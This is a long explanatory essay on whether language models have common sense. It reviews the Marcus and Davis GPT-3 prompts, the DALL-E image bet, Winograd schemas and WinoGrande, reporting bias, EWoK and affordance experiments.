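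Davis and Marcus also found prompts on which GPT-3 had got worse. Six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join. In 2020 GPT-3 correctly made it seven, and in 2022 it made it five. However, the 2020 answer came from temperature 0 and the 2022 answer from a single random draw. At temperature T, a token with probability pᵢ is drawn with probability

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose a model gives "seven" a probability of 0.6 and "five" 0.4. At temperature 0 it always answers "seven". At 0.7 it answers "seven" about 64% of the time and "five" about 36%, so the same model could have given both answers.

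Another prompt shows a more convincing decline. A hotel keeper tells a walker that anyone who reaches Gloucester, the town with the big Masonic lodge, has gone too far north. The walker sets off, daydreams, and looks up to see the lodge. Both runs in 2020 identified the mistake, and Marcus and Davis counted one of them among GPT-3's more impressive successes. The 2022 model recommended continuing north, but with only one run per prompt, nobody can tell how often it would have given that answer.

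### What a fixed failure proves

Alexander saw a cycle in which a company releases a model, Marcus finds simple tasks that it fails, a bigger model does those tasks, and Marcus finds slightly harder ones. Alexander accepted that people might have a kind of intelligence these models lack, but argued that Marcus's examples could not be evidence of it if the next model handled them.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that the models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly. He denied that this was a fundamental change, arguing that they still had no internal model of the world and that anyone who tried could still make them fail. For him, the question was whether the same general kind of failure recurred, regardless of how the models did on "the specific strings that Ernie and I tested".

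He also suggested that OpenAI might have added the published examples to its secret training data. Alexander had tried to guard against this by pairing each prompt with a similar one of his own, and found no sign of it. The full rerun also suggests that contamination had little effect in 2022. Nearly all the prompts had been on the web for almost two years, and GPT-3 still failed 40% of them. This isn't conclusive, because the same web page contained GPT-3's wrong answers, and a model that had memorised the page would have learned those too.

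A more serious problem is that Alexander treated the new model as a test of size. He described it as bigger, but Marcus identified it as InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions. That training alone could explain why the model now answered the dry-cleaning question. The retest shows that later models of this general type did better, but not that scale was the reason.

Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures of physical and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, declined because he expected the same. They disagreed about the trend. Each model had solved more problems than the last, and Alexander saw no reason why the series should stop short of human level. He put the chance that it would get there at close to 50%. He also gave the prompts to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's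 63%. One child is a tiny sample, but Alexander argued that a five-year-old isn't missing a part of the brain that adults have, so failing a quarter of the questions can't show that a network lacks the machinery for common sense.

Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, replied that he had offered the failures as evidence, not proof. He gave a 90% chance that human-level AI would need a new paradigm and an 80% chance that it would need symbol manipulation. He said he would admit error on video if a model just like GPT-3, only bigger, could read whole novels, watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters and say when to laugh. Developers have since added much more than size, so nobody has run that test as he set it.

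The psychologist Steven Pinker defended the prompts on different grounds. He saw them as tests of the hypothesis that human language works the way GPT-3 does, and thought it normal for such tests to become more demanding as models improve. There was already other evidence against the hypothesis, such as the fact that GPT-3 needed about half a trillion words of training, while children need roughly three years of speech. On this view, a later model could pass every prompt and still be a poor theory of the human mind. That seems right as a point about people, but Marcus and Davis had also made a claim about machines, that more data "does not make for trustworthy intelligence". The later successes count against that claim, at least for the kinds of problem Marcus and Davis chose to illustrate it. How much they count depends on whether they extend to new problems of the same kind.

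### The prompts after 2022

*Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* (2025) reports that GPT-4 correctly answered most of the prompts GPT-3 had failed, but doesn't list its answers. It also describes a small retest of newer complaints. Marcus had asked ChatGPT's free version for tables of facts about American states and Canadian provinces and found errors in them. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 listed all 50 states, added population densities and counted the vowels in the states' names without making those errors.

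That year, a reader told Marcus that a current model gave the correct answer, that Peter loves Susan. Marcus replied that specific public examples are a poor test of broad abilities because developers can train on them. This objection was stronger than it had been in 2022, because the prompts, the intended answers and the argument about them had now been on the web for years.

Nobody seems to have published a full rerun of the 80 prompts on a model from 2024 or later. Current models would very probably pass nearly all of them. It would be more useful to write new variants of each prompt, such as mixing a different liquid into the cranberry juice, and run every variant many times.

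### The image bet

Alexander's 2022 post began as a defence of a bet about AI-generated images. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but when a prompt asked for lipstick on the fox, the model often put it on the astronaut. A commenter, Vitor, believed getting such relations right would require a real internal model of the world. Alexander expected better models to get them right soon, and the two bet $100.

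Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the terms. There were five prompts:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick
- a pixel-art farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

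In June 2025 the best available model would draw ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was right in every detail.

These terms mainly tested whether a model could ever draw the scene, rather than how reliably it did so. A model that gets a scene right only one time in ten has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of producing at least one correct picture in ten tries. With that chance on each prompt, it would win the bet about 77% of the time.

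Even so, it took nearly the full three years. DALL-E 2 scored none out of five. In September 2022 Alexander announced that Google's Imagen had got three, but raters at the data-labelling company Surge accepted only one, and he withdrew the claim. DALL-E 3 managed two in January 2024. By Alexander's own count, Imagen 3 reached three that December. On 1 June 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o got all five, each on the first try, far exceeding the terms. Gwern, the agreed judge, ruled that Alexander had won. Vitor also conceded, but complained that Alexander had shifted the terms slightly and announced results without consulting him. Alexander accepted the criticism in *Open Thread 390*.

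In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won but denied that GPT-4o had mastered such scenes in general, because the prompts had been public for three years. He asked it for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander replied that GPT-4o also succeeded on new prompts about as hard as the original five. Marcus had reported one such success himself, on a nightclub scene in which a scientist carries a red basketball balanced on a blue frisbee. Success on new prompts makes it unlikely that contamination explains the whole improvement.

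Alexander had also found that GPT-4o could not quite draw a fox that wore lipstick, held a red basketball and a newspaper with a particular headline, and had a raven with a key on its shoulder. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and expected models to overcome the limit by drawing part of a picture, checking the prompt and then continuing. Marcus blamed limitations inherent in language models, and predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

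## Winograd schemas and the common-sense facts that people seldom write down

Marcus and Davis had to read and judge each of GPT-3's answers themselves. Eight years earlier, Davis had helped design a test of common sense that needs no human judge, because each question has only two possible answers. A typical question gives the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" and asks what is too big. The answer is obviously the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", the answer is the suitcase.

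Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, called such a pair a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 doctoral thesis contains the first example. In that example, councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence in one sentence, and because "they" advocated it in the other.

### Why one word has to change the answer

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed these questions as an alternative to the Turing Test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. They disliked that the machine has to deceive people by inventing details such as its height and parents. They also noted that programs in such contests got by on jokes and evasions, which are hard to grade and aren't possible when a question has only two allowed answers.

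The changed word rules out many tricks. For example, a program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun gives the same answer to both versions of a schema, so it is wrong on one of them. If the examiners draw one version of each pair at random, the program will score about 50%, the same as guessing.

Word associations are harder to exclude, because they can change along with the word that is swapped. Levesque and his co-authors rejected a schema in which women stop taking pills because they are "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", since only the women can be pregnant. They also rejected one in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because it is going so fast. "Racecar" and "fast" often occur together, so they suggested using a delivery truck instead. They thought that, without such cases, a large collection of text would probably not help much, and that a program would have to work out what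 was going on.

### From guessing to 90%

The only contest took place in 2016, when six programs tried 60 pronoun questions. The best program got 58% of them right, according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), which Marcus wrote with Kocijan, Davis and other colleagues.

Language models soon did much better. Researchers usually test a model by replacing the pronoun with each candidate noun in turn and checking which version the model gives a higher probability. Most report accuracy on the same 273 sentences.

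| Year | System | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rules applied to the results of web searches | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Recurrent language models | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% |
| 2019 | BERT, with further training on pronoun questions | 72.5% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, with further training on a larger set of such questions | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, without such training | 88.3% |
| | People, in two studies | 92.1% and 96.5% |

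A trick that ignores the changed word cannot explain RoBERTa's 90% accuracy. Errors on a tenth of the sentences can affect at most a fifth of the pairs, so RoBERTa got both versions right in roughly four out of five pairs or more.

Associations with the changed word explain some of the score. In 2018 Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that simple word patterns could solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees. But a program that solved all 37 and guessed the rest would score only 57%. If associations explain the rest of the score, they must be much subtler.

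### WinoGrande and its filter

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, set out to remove the subtler ones too. They paid online workers to write pairs of sentences, each built around a word from a randomly chosen how-to article so that the topics would vary. Other workers checked the results, and about 53,000 sentences survived. The researchers then applied a filter called AFLITE, which works like this:

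1. Train RoBERTa on 6,000 of the sentences and discard them. Use the trained network to turn each of the other 47,000 into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
2. Train 64 very simple classifiers, each on the embeddings of 10,000 randomly chosen sentences, and have each one predict the answers to the sentences it has not seen.
3. Score each sentence by the share of these predictions that are right.
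4. Delete up to 500 of the highest-scoring sentences, provided they score at least 0.75, and start again from step 2. Stop when a round finds fewer than 500 to delete or fewer than 10,000 remain.

In the first round, about 50 of the 64 classifiers make a prediction for each sentence. If 45 of them are right, the sentence scores 0.9 and is a candidate for deletion. The idea is that a classifier this simple can't reason about the situation, so some regularity in the wording must be giving the answer away.

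In one deleted pair of sentences, a monkey loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because he found "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. "Exciting" is the pleasant word, so it goes with the balls he loved. Whether this is a shortcut is debatable, since knowing that animals play with what excites them is a small piece of common sense.

The filter left 12,282 sentences, on which people scored 94.0%. RoBERTa scored 79.1% after training on about 41,000 examples, most of which the filter had rejected. When given only the words next to the gap, such as "because the … is too large", it scored 50.0%, so it was using the rest of the sentence. But RoBERTa did no better than chance when trained on the 9,248 filtered examples alone, whereas it scored 74.7% after training on about 10,000 examples from the unfiltered set. Along with misleading examples, the filter seems to remove easy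 ones that a network needs in order to learn the task.

Sakaguchi and his colleagues warned that models might be solving the older problems for the wrong reasons. Their own set stayed difficult for models for about two years, until a system called UNICORN scored 91.3% in 2021. GPT-4 later scored 87.5% with only a few examples in its prompt.

WinoGrande also has flaws. One item says that a doctor diagnosed Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and asks which of them had terrible nerves. "Nerves" and "anxiety" often appear together in text, so this item has the same problem as the racecar example. Kocijan and colleagues also found that 56% of the filtered sentences no longer had their twin. These sentences lack the main protection of the original design, which was that a trick that works on one sentence of a pair should fail on the other.

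### Why its designers called the test defeated

In a 2022 paper with Marcus and others, Davis and Morgenstern, who had designed the challenge, concluded that programs had beaten it without showing common sense. They thought the mistake was to assume that a machine must use common sense to work out what such pronouns refer to, because people do. In a 2011 email to Davis, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted that clever engineers would find brute-force techniques for this one kind of sentence without making progress on the problem of understanding.

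One reason they gave is that a network specially trained on pronouns may be able to use a fact about size only to interpret pronouns, whereas a person who knows why the trophy won't fit can also pack a suitcase, follow a film of someone packing one, or program a robot to do it. They also noted that the schemas cover a narrow range, with very little about crafts, farming, or what one person thinks another believes, for example. Finally, models that picked the right noun often could not pick the right explanation from a list.

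The last reason is the most direct evidence, because it concerns the same sentences. The others show only that a high score doesn't prove common sense, not that the models lacked it. To argue that they lacked it, the paper relies mostly on failures elsewhere, including the GPT-3 prompts of 2020. That was reasonable in 2022, but many of those failures have since disappeared. The objection about special training doesn't apply to GPT-3, which scored 88.3% without any.

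The change of mind is also uncomfortable because in 2012 the designers wrote that the only sensible explanation for people's ability to answer was that they used background knowledge. When programs acquired the same ability, one could conclude either that the test was poor or that the programs had picked up some of that knowledge. The scores fit both conclusions, so choosing between them depends on how well the programs answer when the questions change.

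### Memorised sentences and reworded ones

The original schemas have been on the web since 2011, and the training text of many language models includes them. RedPajama, a public collection of training text, contains 58.2% of them. Brown and colleagues found 132 in GPT-3's training text, although GPT-3's accuracy was only 2.6% lower on the sentences that did not overlap with that text.

Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, tested the effects of both memorisation and wording. They reworded the 1,267 public test sentences of WinoGrande, except for about a hundred faulty or doubtful ones, so that the gap came at the end. They did the same for 100 of the original Winograd sentences. The content stayed the same, so a model that understood the situation should have done equally well on both versions.

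| Model | WinoGrande, original → reworded | Winograd, original → reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 78% → 70% | 88% → 66% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% → 68% | 86% → 58% |
| OPT 66B | 69% → 58% | 82% → 58% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% → 52% | 79% → 49% |

Every model did worse overall on the reworded WinoGrande sentences. When the researchers sorted the sentences into those about physical objects, people, numbers, space and time, the drop appeared almost everywhere. The only exceptions were two of the smaller OPT models, which both improved on time, and one of them on space as well. (The researchers had planned a "causal" category as well, but dropped it because every sentence belonged in it.)

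Memorised answers can't explain much of the drop on WinoGrande. Pythia's training text contained none of these sentences, and its accuracy still fell by 11 points. RedPajama contained 22 of them, mostly quoted in academic papers. Models trained on it did not do significantly better on those 22, though that is too few to rule out an effect.

A change in the scoring is a more likely cause. For the original sentences, the researchers put each option in the gap and compared the probabilities of the words that followed, such as "is too big". For the reworded ones, they compared the probabilities of the options themselves. A model might score "suitcase" higher than "trophy" partly because it is more common, or a short name higher than a long one because each extra token lowers the total probability. Gevers and colleagues think the new method measures understanding better, but it also introduces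 these biases. Scores depend on the method. Google reported 83.7% on WinoGrande for the largest Gemma 2 model, which got only 66% on the original sentences in this study.

The larger drop on the Winograd sentences is more informative, because the scoring changed in the same way for both sets. Llama 2 70B lost 8 points on WinoGrande and 22 on Winograd. The 14-point difference is a rough estimate of how much familiarity with the famous sentences had helped, though with 100 sentences it could be off by about ten points. All the models tested date from 2022 to 2024, and none was a reasoning model.

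### What writers leave out

An older reason to doubt that text can teach common sense comes from Douglas Lenat, who began building the Cyc database in 1984. He argued that a machine most needs the knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because their writers assume every reader already has it.

In 2013 Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme described a related problem, which they called reporting bias. People write about what is unusual and skip what is normal. They found the word "murdered" more often than "breathed" in a large body of text. A program that estimated how often things happen from how often people write about them would rank murder as more common than breathing.

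Colour is a convenient test because people seldom write that a banana is yellow. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) collected people's judgements of the colours of 521 common objects and found that this reporting bias limited how well models trained only on text could match them. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) reports that models' answers were closer to what Wikipedia contains than to what people see, and that larger versions were no better.

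Earlier studies had found that small models such as GPT-2 exaggerate the bias in their training text. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked two much larger models, GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, for the typical colours of objects and found that they overcame some of this bias.

How often events appear in text still affects models' judgements about them. Models nearly always assign a higher probability to a teacher buying a laptop than to a laptop buying a teacher. They less consistently favour a nanny tutoring a boy over the boy tutoring the nanny, where both are possible but the first is much more likely. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) gives reporting bias as one reason, because ordinary events may be mentioned no more often than strange ones.

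Lenat is right that writers seldom state common-sense facts, but a passage can depend on a fact without stating it. Many people write about sitting on a suitcase's lid to get it shut, or leaving the boots behind, but they seldom write that a suitcase must be bigger than what goes in it. A model will predict such passages better if it has learned something equivalent to the unstated fact. Training on text could therefore teach a model common sense, though not necessarily in a form it can use elsewhere.

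### Writing the facts down, or asking a model for them

Lenat had people write the missing facts by hand, in a logical language that a program could reason with. By 2017, after more than a thousand person-years of work, Cyc contained about 25 million rules and statements.

Antoine Bosselut and colleagues tried a much cheaper method in *COMET* (2019). They further trained an early GPT model on ATOMIC, a collection of some 877,000 everyday inferences that online workers wrote, such as how someone is likely to feel after receiving a compliment. Human raters accepted 77.5% of the inferences the model then produced about events that were not in the collection. When the researchers trained it on ConceptNet, a collection of simpler facts about things, raters accepted 91.7%.

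Peter West and colleagues went further in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2021) and had GPT-3 write the collection itself.

| Collection | Statements | Accepted by human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people (a later version of ATOMIC) | 0.6 million | 86.8% |
| Written by GPT-3 | 6.5 million | 78.5% |
| Written by GPT-3, after strict filtering | 2.5 million | 96.4% |

The filter was a second network trained on people's ratings of a sample of the statements. But it could only select from what GPT-3 had written, so the good statements still came from GPT-3. These figures are hard to reconcile with the view that text contains too little common sense to learn from.

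These results don't show that GPT-3 could apply what it wrote. It could perhaps have written a good sentence about what happens to people who drink juice, yet in a story about someone drinking grape juice, it wrote that the person died. Comparing ATOMIC's size with Cyc's is also misleading, because a single Cyc rule with variables can cover any container and any object, whereas a statement in ATOMIC is a phrase about one kind of event.

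### Ali and the piano

*Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) extends the Winograd pair to test whether a model can apply such knowledge. Each item has two contexts and two targets, and each target fits only one of the contexts. For example, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns left in one context and right in the other. The targets are that the piano is right of Ali and that it is left of Ali. If Ali turns left, the piano ends up on Ali's right.

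With C₁ and C₂ for the contexts and T₁ and T₂ for the matching targets, a model gets full marks if

P(T₁ | C₁) > P(T₁ | C₂) and P(T₂ | C₂) > P(T₂ | C₁)

and half marks if only one of these holds, so guessing earns 50%. Each comparison uses the same target sentence twice. It therefore makes no difference how common the sentence is in text, which removes the most obvious effect of reporting bias.

The set has 4,374 items in 11 domains. Ivanova's team made them from about 880 templates, filling each five times with different names, objects and places. They tested 20 models with downloadable weights and had 1,262 people rate how much sense the combinations made. People scored 95%. The best model, Falcon-40B-Instruct, scored 80%, and GPT-2 scored 66%.

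| Domain | Average of the models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interactions (helping, insulting) | 86% | 95% | 100% |
| Material dynamics (folding cloth, pouring liquid) | 82% | 89% | 91% |
| Physical dynamics (rolling, sliding) | 71% | 92% | 83% |
| Physical relations (bigger, smaller) | 63% | 72% | 89% |
| Spatial relations (left, right, north) | 62% | 75% | 96% |

The models did best on how people treat each other, which people write about most, and worst on where things are. The gap between domains remained after the researchers controlled for sentence length and word frequency. Reporting bias would lead us to expect this pattern. But even a large amount of writing about pianos would not show where Ali's piano is. To answer, a model has to keep track of the scene and update it when Ali turns, so it could have learned what "left" means and still get the answer wrong.

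The human scores are not a perfect standard either. Many participants wrongly accepted that a bakery north of Chao would be south of him once he turned around. The models' scores also depended on details that should not matter. The accuracy of two models varied by about 7 points when the same templates contained different names and objects.

The form of the question made a bigger difference. Llama 3 70B scored 78% when the researchers compared probabilities, but 59% when they asked it to rate each combination from 1 to 5, as people had done, and gave no credit for ties. A smaller model, MPT-7B, dropped from 73% to 2% because it gave nearly every combination the same rating. A model can therefore score low on a prompted test even when it has knowledge that affects its predictions.

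All 20 models came out by the spring of 2024, and the test compared the probabilities of finished sentences, so the models could not work through Ali's turn step by step. Reasoning models can, and those of 2026 would probably get the piano item right. Ivanova and colleagues put the items behind a registration page and a password to keep them out of training data, so testing current models on them would be more informative than repeating the trophy and suitcase schema.

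## Whether models know what objects are for

A newspaper is made for reading, but a person can also hold one up to shield their face from a cold wind. The psychologist James Gibson used the word "affordances" for the uses that an object's physical properties allow, whether or not it was made for them. Unusual uses are a better test of whether a model knows what objects can be used for, because people often write about ordinary uses, such as reading a newspaper, and a model can get those right by repeating its training text.

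### A sweater full of leaves

Glenberg and Robertson (2000), in *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, used unusual uses to challenge the idea that a word's meaning consists in its relations to other words. One of their targets was Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA), a forerunner of language models. LSA starts from a table of how often each word occurs in each of tens of thousands of texts. It then compresses the table until each word has a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

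cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The similarity score for two words is close to 1 if they occur in similar texts and close to 0 if they occur in unrelated ones. A sentence's vector is the average of its words' vectors.

Glenberg and Robertson wrote 18 short stories with three endings each. In one, Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip, so she fills an old sweater with leaves, water or clothes. In another, Mike is freezing on a windy street and can't afford a scarf, so he covers his face with a newspaper, a matchbook or a ski mask. The researchers chose the first two endings of each story so that LSA would score them about the same. Twenty-four students rated how much sense each ending made, from 1 to 7.

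| Ending | Similarity to the rest of the story | Similarity of the two key words | Students' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual but workable (leaves, newspaper) | 0.42 | 0.06 | 4.3 |
| Unworkable (water, matchbook) | 0.43 | 0.06 | 1.3 |
| Closely associated (clothes, ski mask) | 0.43 | 0.25 | 6.1 |

(The key words are pairs such as "pillow" and "leaves". The ratings come from students who judged sense first. The others began by rating how easily they could picture each scene, and their results were similar.)

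The researchers deliberately picked endings that LSA could not separate, so its failure to tell leaves from water was part of the design. They found that people separate them easily, so people must be using something that the cosines leave out. In a second experiment, the same object appeared in both a sensible and a senseless role. Kate could sensibly poke a broom at gum on a ceiling tile, but not get down on her hands and knees to scrape beer off it. This ruled out the explanation that some objects were simply sillier than others.

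Similarity scores don't capture the difference because they depend on where words occur. Texts about faces seldom mention newspapers or matchbooks, so both words get a cosine near 0 with "face". But whether the newspaper works depends on how big it is, how it bends and what wind does to skin. Averaging the word vectors obscures the difference further, because the sentence about Marissa's sweater has 14 words and changing "leaves" to "water" alters only a fourteenth of the average. Word order has no effect, so "filling a sweater with leaves" gets the same vector as "filling leaves with a sweater".

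Glenberg and Robertson concluded that readers think of the objects themselves, work out what a body could do with them, and check whether those actions fit together. They pointed out that glasses can't normally dry wet feet, but a reader who learns that these are novelty glasses carved from sponge immediately accepts that they could. LSA uses the same vector for "glasses" in every story. This is a limitation of LSA rather than of text, since a better method might learn from other sentences that newspapers are large and sponges absorb water.

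### What GPT-3 got partly right

In *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022) repeated the first experiment with the language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3. They measured each model's surprisal at the object in the story, which is higher when the model gives the word a lower probability. If Erik dries his feet after wading barefoot, a model sensitive to affordances should have higher surprisal when he uses his glasses than when he uses his shirt.

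Only GPT-3 passed this test. Its surprisal was reliably higher for the unworkable objects, while BERT and RoBERTa showed no reliable difference. GPT-3 did not distinguish the shirt from a towel, although people found the towel more sensible.

Jones and colleagues also collected new ratings from 123 students. Whether a use was workable explained 34% of the variation in the ratings, and GPT-3's surprisal explained 13%, so they said GPT-3 accounted for about a third of the effect. They concluded that people use more than the statistics of text, but said larger models might narrow the gap.

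The result shows that a model trained only on text can learn something about unusual uses of objects. The "third" is harder to interpret, because surprisal measures how unexpected the next words are, not whether the action they describe would work. GPT-3 was not asked whether glasses can dry feet. Eighteen stories are also too few for a precise estimate.

In 2012, other researchers combined word vectors with people's ratings of how objects look and feel, and the vectors then ranked the three kinds of ending in the same order as people did. This suggests that LSA lacked information about how the objects look and feel. A system might get that information without a body, for instance from descriptions or pictures.

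*TEXT2AFFORD* (Adak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 15 kinds of affordance and found them weak on the uncommon ones. Models trained on images as well as text did not necessarily do better. *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?* (2019) had similarly concluded that the models of its time learned only associations "that are explicitly written down".

### Drawing a circle without a compass

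In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) compared language models with children. They see the models as a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, that passes on what people have already discovered. They argue that discovering something new requires contact with the world. They therefore expected models to know that a hammer drives in nails but to have trouble working out how to drive one in without a hammer.

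In one of their problems, you have to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. You can trace around the teapot, but the ruler is no help. As a comparison, they also asked which of the three objects goes best with a compass, and the expected answer was the ruler. The children were between three and seven years old.

| | Picks the object that goes with the tool | Picks the object that does the job |
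|---|---|---|
| Children (42) | 88% | 85% |
| Adults (30) | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73% | 59% |
| Claude | 70% | 58% |
| FLAN-T5 | 75% | 46% |
| text-davinci-003 (a version of GPT-3) | 60% | 9% |

Guessing would give 33%, so the 9% for text-davinci-003 suggests that association led it to choose objects like the ruler. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough for this kind of innovation.

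Their own figures give some reason to doubt that. All five models had learned mainly from text, yet their scores ranged from 9% to 76%. If text lacked the necessary information, GPT-4 should not have done so well. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) pointed out in *Reasoning about Affordances* that GPT-4 scored about 9 points below the children, who scored more than 10 points below the adults, and that nobody took the children's lower scores to mean that children can't find new uses for things.

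Choosing from three objects is also easier than thinking of a solution. In *Children's limited tooling ability in a novel concurrent tool use task*, Colbourne, Auersperg and Beck (2024) gave children aged four to nine a task in which they had to work out how to use tools, and every age group found it hard. Children can usually learn such tasks by watching someone else. The teapot problem therefore shows that young children recognise an unusual tool when they see one, but not that they readily invent one.

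An earlier version of the article, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik's *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), also describes images made by DALL-E 2, which could show people using the normal tool for a job but not an odd substitute. This is weak evidence about tools in particular, because DALL-E 2 had trouble with unusual arrangements of all kinds, including lipstick on a fox.

### A raccoon dressed as a skunk

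Marcus thought the problem went beyond tools, and that GPT-2 did not understand what makes a thing the kind of thing it is. He borrowed his examples from the psychologist Frank Keil. In Keil's best-known experiments, children heard about a raccoon that doctors had altered to look and smell like a skunk. Younger children often said it was now a skunk, while older ones insisted it was still a raccoon. The older children did accept that a coffeepot rebuilt as a bird feeder had become a bird feeder. Purpose seems to matter to what a man-made object is in a way that it doesn't for animals.

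Marcus gives two examples in which GPT-2 treated a disguised thing as what it was made to look like. It wrote that a raccoon in a skunk costume "will be a skunk", and that an aeroplane painted to look like a dragon will be a dragon. The raccoon is a poor example, because people do say that a child in a costume is going to "be a pirate". The aeroplane is harder to excuse. But two continuations don't show how often GPT-2 made such mistakes, and a current model would almost certainly say that a raccoon in a costume is still a raccoon.

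GPT-2 also failed to identify where water comes out of a kettle when the lid is on. One continuation had it coming out of the top half, and then out of the bottom half too. Marcus argued that a system should be able to derive this fact from general knowledge about containers, rather than needing to find it in text, where people rarely state it. The system could then also handle a kettle with an unfamiliar shape. His other example was a yarn feeder, which holds a ball of yarn in place while a single strand comes out. Two yarn feeders can work in the same way even if they look completely different.

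### Proving that a marble stays in its box

In *Commonsense Reasoning about Containers using Radically Incomplete Information* (2017), Davis, Marcus and Frazier-Logue had set out such knowledge as axioms, general statements in formal logic from which a program can prove others. They wanted a system that could draw conclusions from very little information about a situation. People know that an eel will stay in a closed fish tank without knowing how eels swim, but a physical simulation would need precise shapes and movements.

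Their first sample inference is that an object in a closed, rigid container stays there. For example, if a marble is inside a sealed steel box at noon, one can prove from their axioms that it is still inside at one o'clock.

1. The box is rigid, so it keeps its shape wherever it goes. In their notation this is RigidObject(o) ⇒ RigidHistory(HPlace(o)), where HPlace(o) is the space that object o occupies over time.
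2. If an object keeps its shape, any cavity inside it persists, and nothing can leave the cavity except through the object's own material.
3. The marble moves continuously, so it can't disappear from one place and reappear in another.
4. Suppose that the marble is outside the box at one o'clock. It has then moved continuously out of a cavity with no exit, so at some moment it must have overlapped with the steel.
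5. Two objects never overlap. The marble therefore can't have got out, and must still be inside.

The proof doesn't depend on the size of the marble or what happened to the box in the meantime. It also works backwards, so if the marble was inside at noon and is outside at one o'clock, the box can't have been rigid. Davis and colleagues confirmed this and four other inferences with SPASS, a program that checks proofs. A language model's correct answer to the marble question doesn't similarly guarantee a correct answer about another box.

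The guarantee covers very little, though. A kettle has an opening, so step 2 doesn't apply to it as it stands. Someone would have to add an argument that water can leave only through the spout. Marcus wrote that a robot with these axioms "could perhaps" work out an unfamiliar kettle, and that the yarn feeder would need "some extension". The robot would also need some other way to recognise from the kettle's shape that a hidden spout is an opening before it could apply the axioms.

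The approach had trouble even with simple plans. Davis and colleagues could not find general axioms for when an object can be moved, so they wrote narrower ones, such as a rule for putting a small object into an upright container. They called two of these good rules of thumb and acknowledged exceptions to both. The paper is more than 50 pages long, and the axioms take up most of it.

Five years later, Zeng and Davis (2022), in *Physical Reasoning in an Open World*, turned the idea into a working program, but it reasoned about what they called a "toy microworld" of containers. Neither project showed that the approach could scale to the variety of objects in an ordinary kitchen. Learning the axioms automatically might have helped, but in 2020 Marcus knew of no system that could do it. He was therefore comparing GPT-2's actual mistakes with the hoped-for abilities of a system nobody had built,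 though this doesn't refute his claim that reliable AI needs such knowledge.

### Swimming caps, wigs and a cucumber

Language models meanwhile improved at the tool task without any axioms about containers. Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new problems to reduce the risk that models had seen the answers. Each offered four objects: one that would work, two that were only associated with the missing tool, and one that was irrelevant. For example, the choices for carrying water without a glass were a swimming cap, a plate, a fork and an irrelevant object.

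The researchers tested two models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, sometimes instructing them to assess each object before choosing. In the first experiment, GPT-4o scored 85% with this instruction, less than a percentage point below the 100 human participants. When instead told to name only the chosen object, it scored at least 12 points below them. The second experiment, with 296 people, added a harder version with nine objects and a version with pictures of the original four.

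| | Four objects in words | Nine objects in words | Four objects in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 79% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| GPT-4o, assessing each object | 86% | not tested | 83% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 65% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assessing each object | 81% | not tested | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | 47% | 35% | not tested |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51% | 32% | not tested |

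The best model therefore closed the gap on the four-object problems, in both words and pictures, when it assessed each object first. The gap remained with nine objects, but the researchers left out of those tests the instruction that had helped most with four. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's poor results with pictures show that a model can choose well from a list of words but do much worse when it has to recognise the same objects in pictures.

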